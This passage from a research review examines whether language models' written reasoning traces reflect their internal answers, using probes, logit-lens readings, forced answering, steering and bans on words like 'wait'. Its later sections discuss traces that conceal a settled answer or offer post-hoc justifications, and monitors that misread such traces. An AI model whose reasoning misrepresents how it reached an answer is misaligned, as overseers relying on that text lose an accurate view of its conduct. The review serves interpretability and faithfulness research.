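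A trace counted as having a shift only if it contained a phrase like "wait" or "hold on" and then a substantial revision, such as rejecting a hypothesis or changing methods. GPT-4o judged the traces. In the instructions for human annotators, switching from completing the square to factoring was a shift, but fixing a small arithmetic slip was not.

Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces. For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without, but this comparison is misleading because about 83% of its shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. The results for mathematics alone are more informative:

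| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Hard problems probably cause both shifts and errors. When the researchers compared traces on the same problem, the gap for the smallest model shrank from 18 points to about 8. A model may also change its approach when the first one is already failing, so the remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm.

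The low rate of shifts is compatible with the frequent use of "wait" in other studies, because a model can write "wait" without changing its method, as in the octagon check above. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro would find no shift in such a trace, however often the word appeared. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a list of keywords to find reflections in DeepSeek-R1's output, and "wait" accounted for 97.2% of them.

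A second reason is that their models hardly used the words either. A detector that looked only for the phrases found them in 1.2% of the smallest model's mathematics traces at one sampling setting. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that didn't use "wait". Their accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote the word less than once per 20,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces picked it up. The distilled 32B version of R1 used it about 65 times per 20,000 tokens.

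Qwen2.5 was one of the families without the word, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro were looking for shifts in models that had probably never learned the usual way to mark them. Their mathematics prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens, which left little room for a second approach.

They also tested R1 itself, but those results are hard to use. Its shift rate on MATH-500 is 0.25% or less in the main text but about 5% in the appendix. R1 also solved only about 54% of the problems, whereas Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% for the distilled 32B version, so the setup probably lowered R1's score.

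### Prompting a second look

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration from outside. After a model had answered, they queried it again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. About two wrong answers became right for every right answer that became wrong.

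The abstract links this gain to high uncertainty, but the 8.41-point gain was measured across all samples. To measure uncertainty, the researchers averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over its first response. In a set of 464,000 samples, compared with 320,000 for the main result, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and 5.8 points for the rest. Selection may explain some of this difference. Only 19.7% of the most uncertain responses were correct, and if some of them were unusually bad attempts, a second attempt would tend to be better anyway.

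Other analyses in the paper gave conflicting results about uncertainty. A regression that controlled for the problem and whether the first answer was right found no clear relationship (p = 0.15), but a smaller test with three different prompts found a strong one.

The gain also depended on the model and task. Qwen2.5 7B improved by 6.0 points, but Llama got worse by 4.2. Crosswords improved by half a point and Rush Hour hardly at all. Every second query contained a prompt to reconsider, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of trying again. The results do show that a second look can improve answers even when a model's spontaneous changes of approach usually accompany wrong answers.

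### Banning "wait"

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether the phrase is necessary. They made it almost impossible for models to write any of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "check" and "verify". The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, and then the change in length.

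| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% to 95.5%, −30% | 73.3% to 71.3%, −16% | 66.7% to 68.0%, −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% to 96.0%, −28% | 70.0% to 69.3%, −26% | 59.3% to 62.7%, −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% to 96.7%, −13% | 81.3% to 83.3%, −16% | 66.7% to 64.4%, −14% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so changes of two or three points mean little even when averaged over several runs. But a large drop in accuracy would have been visible. When the researchers used a prompt to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 40%. The 17 words did not seem to help these models, although reasoning clearly did.

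The ban reduced accuracy more on some other tasks. Kimi-VL-A3B, a model that reasons about images, wrote about half as much on four benchmarks, but its accuracy fell on all four, by 1.8 to 7.3 points. A larger image model, QvQ-72B, used 21% to 30% fewer tokens on the same benchmarks and lost 0.1 to 4 points. On two video benchmarks, it used 20% and 27% fewer tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged on one and 1.9 points lower on the other.

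Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, also did worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to training, because these models learned by distillation and Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning. That fits the finding that models pick up "wait" from reasoning traces, but the smaller models may also be less able to find another wording.

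Banning the words did not stop the checking. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment is therefore evidence that the words are often unnecessary, but not that the check is. The researchers compared only final answers and lengths, so the experiment doesn't test the latent answer.

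### Later tests of the ban

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, repeated the ban with a longer list of words that included "I" and "we". They used the distilled 1.5B and 7B versions of R1 and compared the results with those from banning randomly chosen words. The table gives the accuracy of single responses.

| Model | Words banned | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
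|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| | Reflection words | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
| | Random words | 25.7% | 8.8% | 7.3% | 74.6% |
| 7B | None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| | Reflection words | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| | Random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |

Banning reflection words hurt accuracy less than banning random words, and the 7B model improved on three of the four benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that the models kept checking their work without the reflection words. But the researchers limited responses to 4,096 tokens, so a ban that shortens the text could raise accuracy just by letting more responses finish. The 1.5B model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, which suggests that many responses never reached an answer.

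Other researchers ban the words only some of the time. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* blocks "Wait" only where its probability is low. Low probability is more typical of reflections that merely affirm earlier work, and necessary reflections could still begin with other words. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) takes the model's certainty into account, which fits the evidence that low confidence promotes "wait". The method shortened the distilled 7B model's responses on AIME 2024 by 28.7% without lowering accuracy. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, warns that banning all reflection words can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. The accuracy losses of the smaller Qwen3 models support this.

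For newer models, the evidence is less direct. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B wrote "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 96.4% of MATH-500, while the distilled 32B version of R1 wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 89.5%. A model evidently doesn't need to write "wait" often to be accurate, but these two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the word's effect.

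### Rare corrections can justify many checks

Suppose a model checks its answer in 100 traces. In 90, the answer is already right and the check confirms it. In the other 10, the answer is wrong, and the check corrects 4. Removing every check would lower accuracy by four percentage points, although the latent answer stays the same in 96 traces. Checking can therefore be worthwhile even if most checks don't change the answer.

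Real traces contain both kinds. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when checks explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected versions were also more likely than the originals to be used in reaching a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%). This analysis excluded checks that only confirmed a step. Kang, Deng and colleagues found that most reflections are of this confirming kind, and concluded that such reflections bring only marginal improvements when a model answers questions. Reflections in training data still helped, so a check that doesn't improve the current answer may have helped the model learn to get it right.

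Counting reflection words can't show how useful the checks are. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that the distilled 1.5B and 7B models are less accurate on AIME when they use more reflection words, but this pattern would appear even if every check helped, because harder problems lead to both more reflection and more errors.

A steady latent answer also doesn't show whether the written steps could have changed it. In a trace from Li and colleagues, the distilled 14B model had to find the fastest of five runners. The right name had a probability of 0.97 from the first step, and ten further steps of correct arithmetic moved it by at most 0.03. The trace doesn't show what the model would have done if the arithmetic had pointed to another runner.

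Kou and colleagues came closer to testing this by planting an arithmetic error in a partial solution and checking whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar phrase within two sentences. They ran the same test on an error-free copy to count false alarms. Reinforcement learning made these phrases a more sensitive sign of error in OLMo-3 7B, but it also made the model more prone to write them.

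## Does a readable answer mean a settled answer?

Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. If a probe finds "Tomas" there, and Tomas is also the final answer, the probe could have detected a settled answer or only the next word. Han and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by looking at cases where the next name and the final answer differ.

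### Predicting the next name and the final answer

The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which a model must identify the correct candidate among several. Every candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random position, so surface cues don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote their reasoning as ordinary text, without a separate thinking mode.

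The researchers kept only traces that ended in the right answer. In each one, they looked for the first place where the model named a wrong candidate before naming the right one. In the trace "Mira breaks the second rule, so it must be Tomas", that place is "Mira". They trained one probe at the token before the wrong name to predict the next name (Mira), and another of the same design at the same token to predict the final answer (Tomas).

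The two probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right one would score 1/(K − 1). Han and colleagues subtract these chance levels, averaged over the puzzles:

gap = (accuracy for next name − average of 1/(K − 1)) − (accuracy for final answer − average of 1/K)

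| Model | Traces | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |

The probe could almost always read the next name but could barely read the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer became readable only close to where the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. A researcher who measured only the token before the answer would have found it highly readable but learned little about when the model had settled on it.

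A low score can also mean that a probe is too weak. To check, the researchers added the vector for the correct candidate to the activations and retrained the probe. The retrained probe was right 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The probe can therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, but the model could store its answer in another form.

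The simplest explanation for the low score is that the models hadn't worked out the answer yet. Llama's accuracy on these puzzles was at chance when it answered directly and 51% when it reasoned first. If so, the final-answer probe had no answer to detect, and the experiment doesn't show an answer probe picking up the next name instead of the answer. It does show that the next name can be very clear in the activations when almost nothing about the answer is, so a high score is ambiguous when the next name is also the answer. A more direct test would train a probe on activations from just before the model writes its final answer, then apply it just before the model names a wrong candidate.

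In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues also found that they could often change the next name the model wrote without changing its final answer. They replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another candidate's name in the same trace. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. The small effect on the answer is more informative than the large effect on the next name, which is expected because those activations have to contain that name. However, the model still had access to the puzzle and its earlier reasoning.

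### A case where the final answer is easier to read

The result was reversed for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Han and colleagues used a probe that pools activations over the whole trace so far, like the one Boppana and colleagues used on R1. They tested it on 467 questions outside the training data, and this time they included traces with wrong answers. The next-letter target was the first option letter that appeared within the next 64 tokens. They used every position in the reasoning where that letter differed from the model's final answer.

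The table shows how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common letter.

| Layer | Next letter | Final answer | Next letter minus final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.230 | 0.628 | −0.398 |
| 31 | 0.173 | 0.576 | −0.403 |

Other results also suggest that the probe had found the model's own answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 12% of the time. It also did well before the text had mentioned any option letter, beating the baseline by 0.402. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the baseline by only 0.175. On questions with readings both before and after the text first mentioned the final letter, accuracy was 73% before the mention and 90% after it.

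The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The final answer stays the same throughout a trace, so a probe that pools the text can keep using one early clue. The next letter keeps changing, so even the best single guess for each question would be right only 57.7% of the time. The next letter may also be dozens of tokens away, whereas in DecisionDepth the name came immediately after the token the probe used.

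The cause of the reversal is unknown because the model, task, positions and probe all differ between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors by testing two models on both tasks with the same kind of probe. Neither DecisionDepth test produced usable results, because the next-name probes didn't train reliably. On MMLU, the reading from Qwen3.5-4B was also better for the final answer, by 0.356 at layer 19, but the researchers had relaxed one of their rules for this test after a training check failed.

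Qwen3.5-4B gave opposite results in the two settings, so a difference between models is probably not the whole explanation. The task may matter more. A model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question, but it has to derive the answer to a DecisionDepth puzzle step by step. This explanation would fit the late answers that Kudo and colleagues found in simple arithmetic, but nobody has tested it with the other factors held fixed.

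### Measuring the preference without a probe

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of what a probe has learned by using the model's own probabilities for fixed "yes" and "no" phrases:

δ = log P("yes" phrases | text so far) − log P("no" phrases | text so far)

The difference δ is called the log-odds. A positive value favors "yes" and a negative value favors "no". If we consider only these phrases, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)), so δ = 2 corresponds to about 88%.

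In the basic task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Two other versions changed the wording of the prompt or the answer, and a fourth task compared two sums.

The commitment time is the first token at which δ favors the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the favored answer doesn't change before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the verdict. Zhang and colleagues also ran a replication with stricter control over the output format.

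| Task | Tokens up to the verdict | Mean lead | Mean lead in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Parity, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Parity, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The model's preference therefore settled before the verdict in every task. The preference matched the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In the comparison task, eight traces settled early on a wrong answer.

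The lead of 17 to 31 tokens exaggerates how long the answer was hidden from a reader. The study counts the answer as visible only when the verdict appears, but the parity template asks for "even" or "odd" on the line before, and a reader who sees "even" there knows the verdict should be "yes". The replication's lead of three to five tokens is roughly the distance between the parity word and the verdict. Some of the lead may therefore come after the text has given the answer in another form.

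Early in the template, δ can also compare two phrases that the model is very unlikely to write next, since it would almost never give its verdict right after the first partial sum. This may be one reason the favored answer changed two to seven times per trace on average in the parity tasks.

### Why replaying a deterministic trace proves nothing

Cutting a trace and letting the model continue is uninformative if the model always picks the most probable next token. The text before the cut is unchanged, so the model reproduces the rest of the trace.

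This happens wherever the cut is, including before the first token. So the test would always show the answer as settled from the start, even if a different third word would have led to "no". Zhang and colleagues used deterministic traces, but δ can still vary within a trace because it compares the probabilities of both answers at every token.

They also tested whether changing δ would change the answer, by steering the activations at the last token. At the greatest strength, 68% of the readings moved in the intended direction, but the average shift was only 0.12, while the average reading was 2.58 away from the point where the favored answer changes. The favored answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and none of the model's written verdicts changed. Cox and colleagues did change many answers by steering at every token the model wrote, so the weak result could be due to the choice of intervention.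 The experiment shows that δ responds to the activations, but not that the measured preference controls the verdict.

### Answers that appear early and become stable late

A model may also be able to give the right answer early in its written solution but not a few sentences later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on four-digit and six-digit additions. The study cut the written solutions of versions from three stages of training after each heading, sentence or calculation, and forced the version to answer at each cut.

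In solutions that ended correctly, the forced answers were often right before any reasoning. Accuracy then dropped sharply after the first few steps and recovered near the end. The study also measured when an answer became stable, meaning that the forced answer was correct at one cut and at every later one. It did this for each combination of the version that wrote the solution and the version that answered:

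| Position in the solution | Solutions with a stable correct answer |
|---|---|
| Halfway | 0% to 18.8% |
| 80% | 0% to 44.4% |
| End | 40.0% to 84.4% |

The drop doesn't prove that the model had lost the answer. If the model has just worked out the hundreds column, its forced answer may repeat that partial result. The definition also excludes answers that are stable but wrong, and it counts a long-held answer as unstable if there is a single bad reading near the end. The figures are therefore a cautious estimate of when answers settle, but they do show that a correct forced answer at the start is a poor predictor of the next one.

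In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how early the final answer can be read in twelve kinds of task. Their Tele-Lens works like the logit lens but passes the activations through a small trained network before the unembedding. They used it on Qwen3-32B and on a Qwen2.5-7B model they trained for these tasks.

In one task, the models worked through a sequence one digit at a time to decide whether a particular digit appeared an even or odd number of times. For Qwen3-32B, the lens gave the right answer a probability of 51% when one digit was left to count and 94% as soon as the model had counted it. For the specially trained model, the probability rose from 51% to 97%. The full sequence was in the prompt from the start, but the answer became readable only after the last step. Since the model was then close to writing its answer, the jump could partly reflect the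 words it was about to write, as in DecisionDepth.

On commonsense questions and MMLU, the lens detected some information about the answer almost immediately. But on nearly all of the tasks, the best early reading was less accurate than the answers the model gave without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations contain a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a planned solution. The lower accuracy may instead mean that the lens missed part of what the model could use, because it reads one token at a time, like the single-token probe that failed on R1.

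The early signal was reliable for some questions. When the lens was very confident within the first five tokens, Xu and colleagues skipped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer directly. This happened on 16.2% of the commonsense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the digit-counting problems. Across all twelve tasks, average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, but the method skipped the reasoning on just 2.8% of questions.

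### Checking a claimed latent flip

Suppose forced answering shows a change from B to C, as in the shop example, but the written reasoning includes no mention of it. The readout could still have caused the change. Five checks would make the claim that the model's internal answer changed more convincing.

Forced answering and resampling can give very different pictures of a model's answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 90 points where the distilled 1.5B version of R1 gave a correct forced answer to a mathematics problem, then inserted a sentence claiming that the correct answer was some other number. Forced answers right after this sentence were correct only 32.2% of the time. But when the model continued reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the sentence. Forced answering would show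 a flip in most of these cases, while resampling would show hardly any change in the final answer. Researchers who report a flip should therefore specify whether they mean the answer the model would give now or the one it will probably reach.

For a probe, a **next-word control** means training another probe to predict the next candidate at the same positions, then checking that the final-answer probe still works where the two differ. The order of the options also matters, because models often discuss A, B, C and D in turn, which makes the next letter easy to guess. In one test by Han and colleagues, a next-letter probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 42.6%, when they had expected about a third.

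Forced answers need a similar control. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They repeatedly forced it to choose a direction while it reasoned about its next move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% early in the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The rise was almost identical when they used only text from before the model first named a move as its choice. The model was therefore not just repeating a choice it had already written, though it may have been about to write one.

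A flip that appears with only one forcing prompt may be due to that prompt's wording, so it helps to test several. Zhang and colleagues compared full verdict phrases with the bare answer words, and the two favored the same answer in 89% to 100% of readings, depending on the task. Zhou and colleagues compared forced answers with answers the model gave after truncation without the forcing text. Both were correct or both were wrong in 85.7% of cases. This much agreement is enough for many averages, but some individual flips could still depend on the prompt.

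Wording can matter even more when another model interprets the activations. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Qwen usually recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo then took activations from 16 responses, at the point where Qwen wrote its recommendation to walk, and gave them to an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The oracle identified the recommendation in 2 cases when asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 when asked whether it would say walk or drive. The activations were the same for both questions, though the sample is tiny.

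Probes also need to work on prompt formats they weren't trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict δ from activations. The correlation between predicted and true values was about 0.95 when the training and test prompts had the same format, but fell to between 0.38 and 0.44 when the probes were trained on the other formats and tested on the reworded prompt.

A strong reading can disappear quickly. Zhang and colleagues tried stopping at the first token where δ was at least 2 in either direction and the last three available readings favored the same answer. On the parity tasks, that answer matched the final one 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In the grid task, GPT-OSS-20B's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The chance of a change from one reading to the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth.

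Persistence also depends on the readout. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where the 1.5B model first gave a correct forced answer and let it continue four times from each. In 348 cases, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. This is much more stable than the Olmo results, but the measures differ, since a final answer can be correct even if some forced answers along the way are wrong. Researchers should decide how long an answer must last to count as settled before they look for flips, and use the same readout throughout.

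The last check is an intervention, which tests whether changing the measured preference also changes what the model does. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning text from another decision, the model's forced moves followed that text, but editing activations gave them only limited control. In the addition study, probes could predict some of the carries, but steering along a probe's direction changed the answer no more than steering in random directions did.

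A failed intervention is informative only if the method works somewhere. Han and colleagues steered activations just before the model wrote its answer and changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from their steering results elsewhere in the trace. In the shop example, researchers could first confirm that pushing the activations toward B can change an answer, then apply the same push just after the flip to C. If the model still answered C as often as before, the readout might have tracked something the final answer didn't depend on, or the model might have worked out C again from the text.

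## What the cases share, and why steady text is taken for a settled answer

The table compares the eight cases. "Steady" and "moved" refer to what the researchers tracked in each case, which was the text, the answer or the model's confidence.

| Case | Models | Readout | What stayed steady | What moved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Four Qwen3 models, GPT-OSS-20B | Forced answering after every sentence | The answer on nearly all tool choices | The answer on most numeric problems | Nobody scored the text |
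| Bigelow and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Resampling at every token | The flow of the text | The most likely answer, at a single word | Hand-picked examples |
| Li and colleagues | Nine open models, 7B to 32B | Logit lens after every step | The correct answer's probability, during many later steps | That probability, sometimes with no matching change in the text | Tracks only the correct answer |
| Cox and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 | Probe before the reasoning, then steering | The logic of some texts | The answer | The researchers forced the change |
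| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | Probe and forced answering | The probe's answer in many easy traces | The text, which reviewed and reconsidered | A pooled probe can lag behind the model |
| Cheng and colleagues | Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and distilled R1, all 32B | Stated confidence and steering | The written answer | Confidence and the number of checks | No reading of the answer between proposals |
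| Zhao and colleagues | Eleven open models | Forced answering after altered steps | The answer, after changes to many steps | The text, including checks that repeated a result | Forcing cuts off a step's effect on later text |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B | Two probes at the same token | The final answer | The next name or letter in the text | Task, model and probe changed together |

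### Where the results agree

When a model can recall an answer, researchers can often detect that answer well before the text states it. Forced answering, probes and the logit lens all support this. These methods have different weaknesses, so a fault in one is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Answers that depend on intermediate results usually settle later. Several studies also found that words such as "wait" don't reliably show whether the answer is still unsettled.

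The eight studies are not fully independent. All except the one by Bigelow and colleagues include a Qwen model or a Qwen-based distillation of R1, and many of the questions come from the same few benchmarks. A quirk of the Qwen family could therefore look like a general property of language models.

How often a single model changes its answer varies widely by task. Datta and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, at medium reasoning effort, changed its answer at least once on 92% of numeric problems, 50% of multiple-choice questions, 12% of search queries and 7% of tool choices. Some of this spread comes from how they compared answers, since they counted two similar search queries as the same. Even so, a single overall rate for the model would depend mainly on which tasks were included.

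### Conflicts that come from the measurements

Cheng and colleagues found only one written answer in 84% to 89% of traces, whereas Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answers changed in about 80% of its numeric traces. Both can be true because Cheng and colleagues started counting at the first sentence that proposed an answer, while Datta and colleagues started with the answer the model had to give before any reasoning.

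Two results for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics also seem to conflict. Datta and colleagues counted 13 to 14 switches per trace, while Scalena and colleagues found that confidence usually rose in one large step. The switch count includes every change in the top token, however small its lead, so it can include many changes that happen while confidence is still low. Smoothing removes brief changes and leaves only two or three switches per trace, which is much closer to a single large step.

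The probe results are harder to reconcile. Boppana and colleagues could decode many MMLU-Redux answers from the start of the trace. Han and colleagues probed for the answer's letter at the end of MMLU prompts and got 26.6% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Their probe could detect a weak signal, since it recovered an artificial one at a tenth of full strength 88% of the time. But it used only one token position, and single-token probes did little better than chance on R1 too.

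Cox and colleagues also read a single position before the reasoning, and their probes worked very well. The difference may be that "yes" means the same thing in every question of their anachronism task, while the letter B on MMLU stands for something different each time. A probe can find the letter only if the activations already connect the model's preferred answer with it.

Han and colleagues argue that their main result is compatible with early answers on easy questions. They probed the model just before it named a wrong candidate, whereas on multiple-choice questions the answer's letter rarely appears before the conclusion. The letter may appear earlier in some traces. R1, for example, went through all four options three times in its answer about the New World Order, so it had many opportunities to mention a letter early.

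### Steady sentences and steady answers

Text is consistent if no sentence contradicts, withdraws or questions an earlier one. This is a relation between sentences, and anyone can check it by reading the trace. A latent answer is consistent if the same answer stays on top at every point:

top answer of p₀ = top answer of p₁ = … = top answer of pₙ

This is a relation between answer distributions, so checking it requires the model as well as the text. Two models can process the same trace and favor different answers along the way. In the shop example, a model that is better at percentages might favor C from the first step of the smooth trace, whereas the original model favored B until step 4. Only the original model would have changed its answer. A reader therefore can't infer the answer trajectory from the wording, even though the text completely determines the activations within any one model.

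Real traces fill all four cells of the grid:

| | Latent answer steady | Latent answer changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Text steady** | The distilled 14B model's race puzzle, with the right runner at 97% from the first step and ten more steps of correct arithmetic | GPT-3.5's actress question, where the likely answer changes from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara at the word "Mia" |
| **Text wavering** | R1's question about the New World Order, with three reviews of the options and B above 90% throughout | R1's Python question, where the text corrects itself at about the time the probe moves from B to C |

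In the actress question, the text is steady but the internal answer is not, and the New World Order question shows the reverse. These two examples are enough to show that neither kind of steadiness implies the other, but not how often each combination occurs. The evidence on frequency is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for cases where the written reasoning wavers but the internal answer stays steady. Boppana and colleagues found this combination with a probe, and Scalena and colleagues found it in other models with forced answering. The repeated proposals that Cheng and colleagues counted fit the same pattern, but nobody checked the model's internal answer between proposals.

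There is also good evidence that the text can waver while the answer changes, because many reversals appear openly in the trace. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, traces with exactly two answers contained 11 to 17 proposals on average, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 9 in traces with one answer. So the text wavers more when the written answer changes. Part of the difference may reflect length, since a longer trace has more room for both proposals and reversals.

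Steady text with a steady answer is probably very common, for example when a model selects a tool, but few researchers have had a reason to study it. The evidence is weakest for steady text with a changing answer, largely because of the limitations listed in the first table. None of the eight cases includes a count of how often the answer changes in unmodified traces that independent readers judge to be one steady argument.

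### Habits that work with people

People usually argue for what they already believe. If someone argues a case for ten minutes without wavering, listeners can reasonably assume that the speaker held the same view at the start and at the end. This assumption is sometimes wrong, since people also invent reasons afterwards, but it is right often enough that listeners come to make it automatically.

It works less well for a language model because each new token depends on the text before it, so a trace tends to remain coherent whatever happens to the latent answer. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the last few tokens of a response are almost certain given the rest. In their head-of-state example, the model's high confidence in the name does not show that a different year, and so a different name, was also likely a few words earlier.

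When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models into a different decision, the text often showed hesitation or conflict. A smooth trace is therefore some evidence that nothing disturbed the model, but weak evidence about which answer was ahead at each point.

Wording also depends on training examples. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and the distilled 32B version of R1 both started from Qwen2.5-32B, and each solves about 90% of MATH-500. But Kou and colleagues found that only the distilled model, which learned from reasoning traces, writes "wait" regularly. A reader might therefore think the distilled model is less confident than Open-Reasoner-Zero.

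### Models as uncooperative speakers

Boppana and colleagues offer a broader explanation, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice observed that people understand each other partly because speakers follow four maxims. They say what they have evidence for (Quality), stay relevant (Relation), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), and express themselves clearly (Manner). Listeners rely on these maxims, so when a friend says "I think it was Tuesday", they assume the friend isn't certain.

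Training that rewards only correct answers encourages some of this behavior by accident. Relevant, well-supported steps tend to help a model reach the right answer, so this training usually rewards Quality and Relation, but not brevity or clarity. Boppana and colleagues use this to explain why traces are mostly on topic and seldom plainly false, yet run too long and don't reveal that the model already favors an answer. A monitor that treats the trace as a cooperative speaker's words will therefore misread it.

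The maxim of Quantity covers both kinds of mismatch, since a trace gives the reader too much when it keeps checking a settled answer and too little when it omits a change of answer. This account mainly explains why such mismatches are possible. It does not predict where or how often a model will change its answer, and Boppana and colleagues concede that it is less helpful when a model justifies an answer it reached for some other reason.

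Cox and colleagues suggest that such justifications could be a useful strategy for the model. If a model is already confident, deriving the answer again adds little for the computation it uses. And if the derivation contains a mistake, the original answer may be more likely to be correct. A model that did this would answer more questions correctly, but its written reasoning would be a worse record of how it reached its answers. This argument about incentives is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

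### Scores for whole responses

Li and colleagues observe that most tests of whether a trace is faithful give each response a single score. Such a test may show that a response is suspect, but it can't show when the model settled on its answer or whether the answer changed partway through. The distilled 32B model got 98.3% of the ProsQA planning questions right, but its lens label and text label matched on only 33% of steps. The made-up names in ProsQA share pieces, which may exaggerate the mismatch, but the accuracy figure would not reveal a real mismatch either.

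Averages over whole responses also rank models differently from step-by-step comparisons. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the agreement score barely correlated (0.05) with a measure of how often models committed early. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the score contains extra information about timing. It could also mean that one or both measures are noisy.

### Four things called consistency

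The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Researchers use "belief" for the output of a probe, for a forced answer and for the probability on a logit lens. Li, Krishnan and Padman even used "latent" for an answer that a judge had found in the written reasoning. "Consistency" has at least four meanings:

| Meaning | What someone compares |
|---|---|
| Consistent text | The sentences of one trace |
| Stable latent answer | The answer distributions at successive points of one trace |
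| Internal consistency | The answers predicted by different layers at one token |
| Self-consistency | The final answers of several separate traces |

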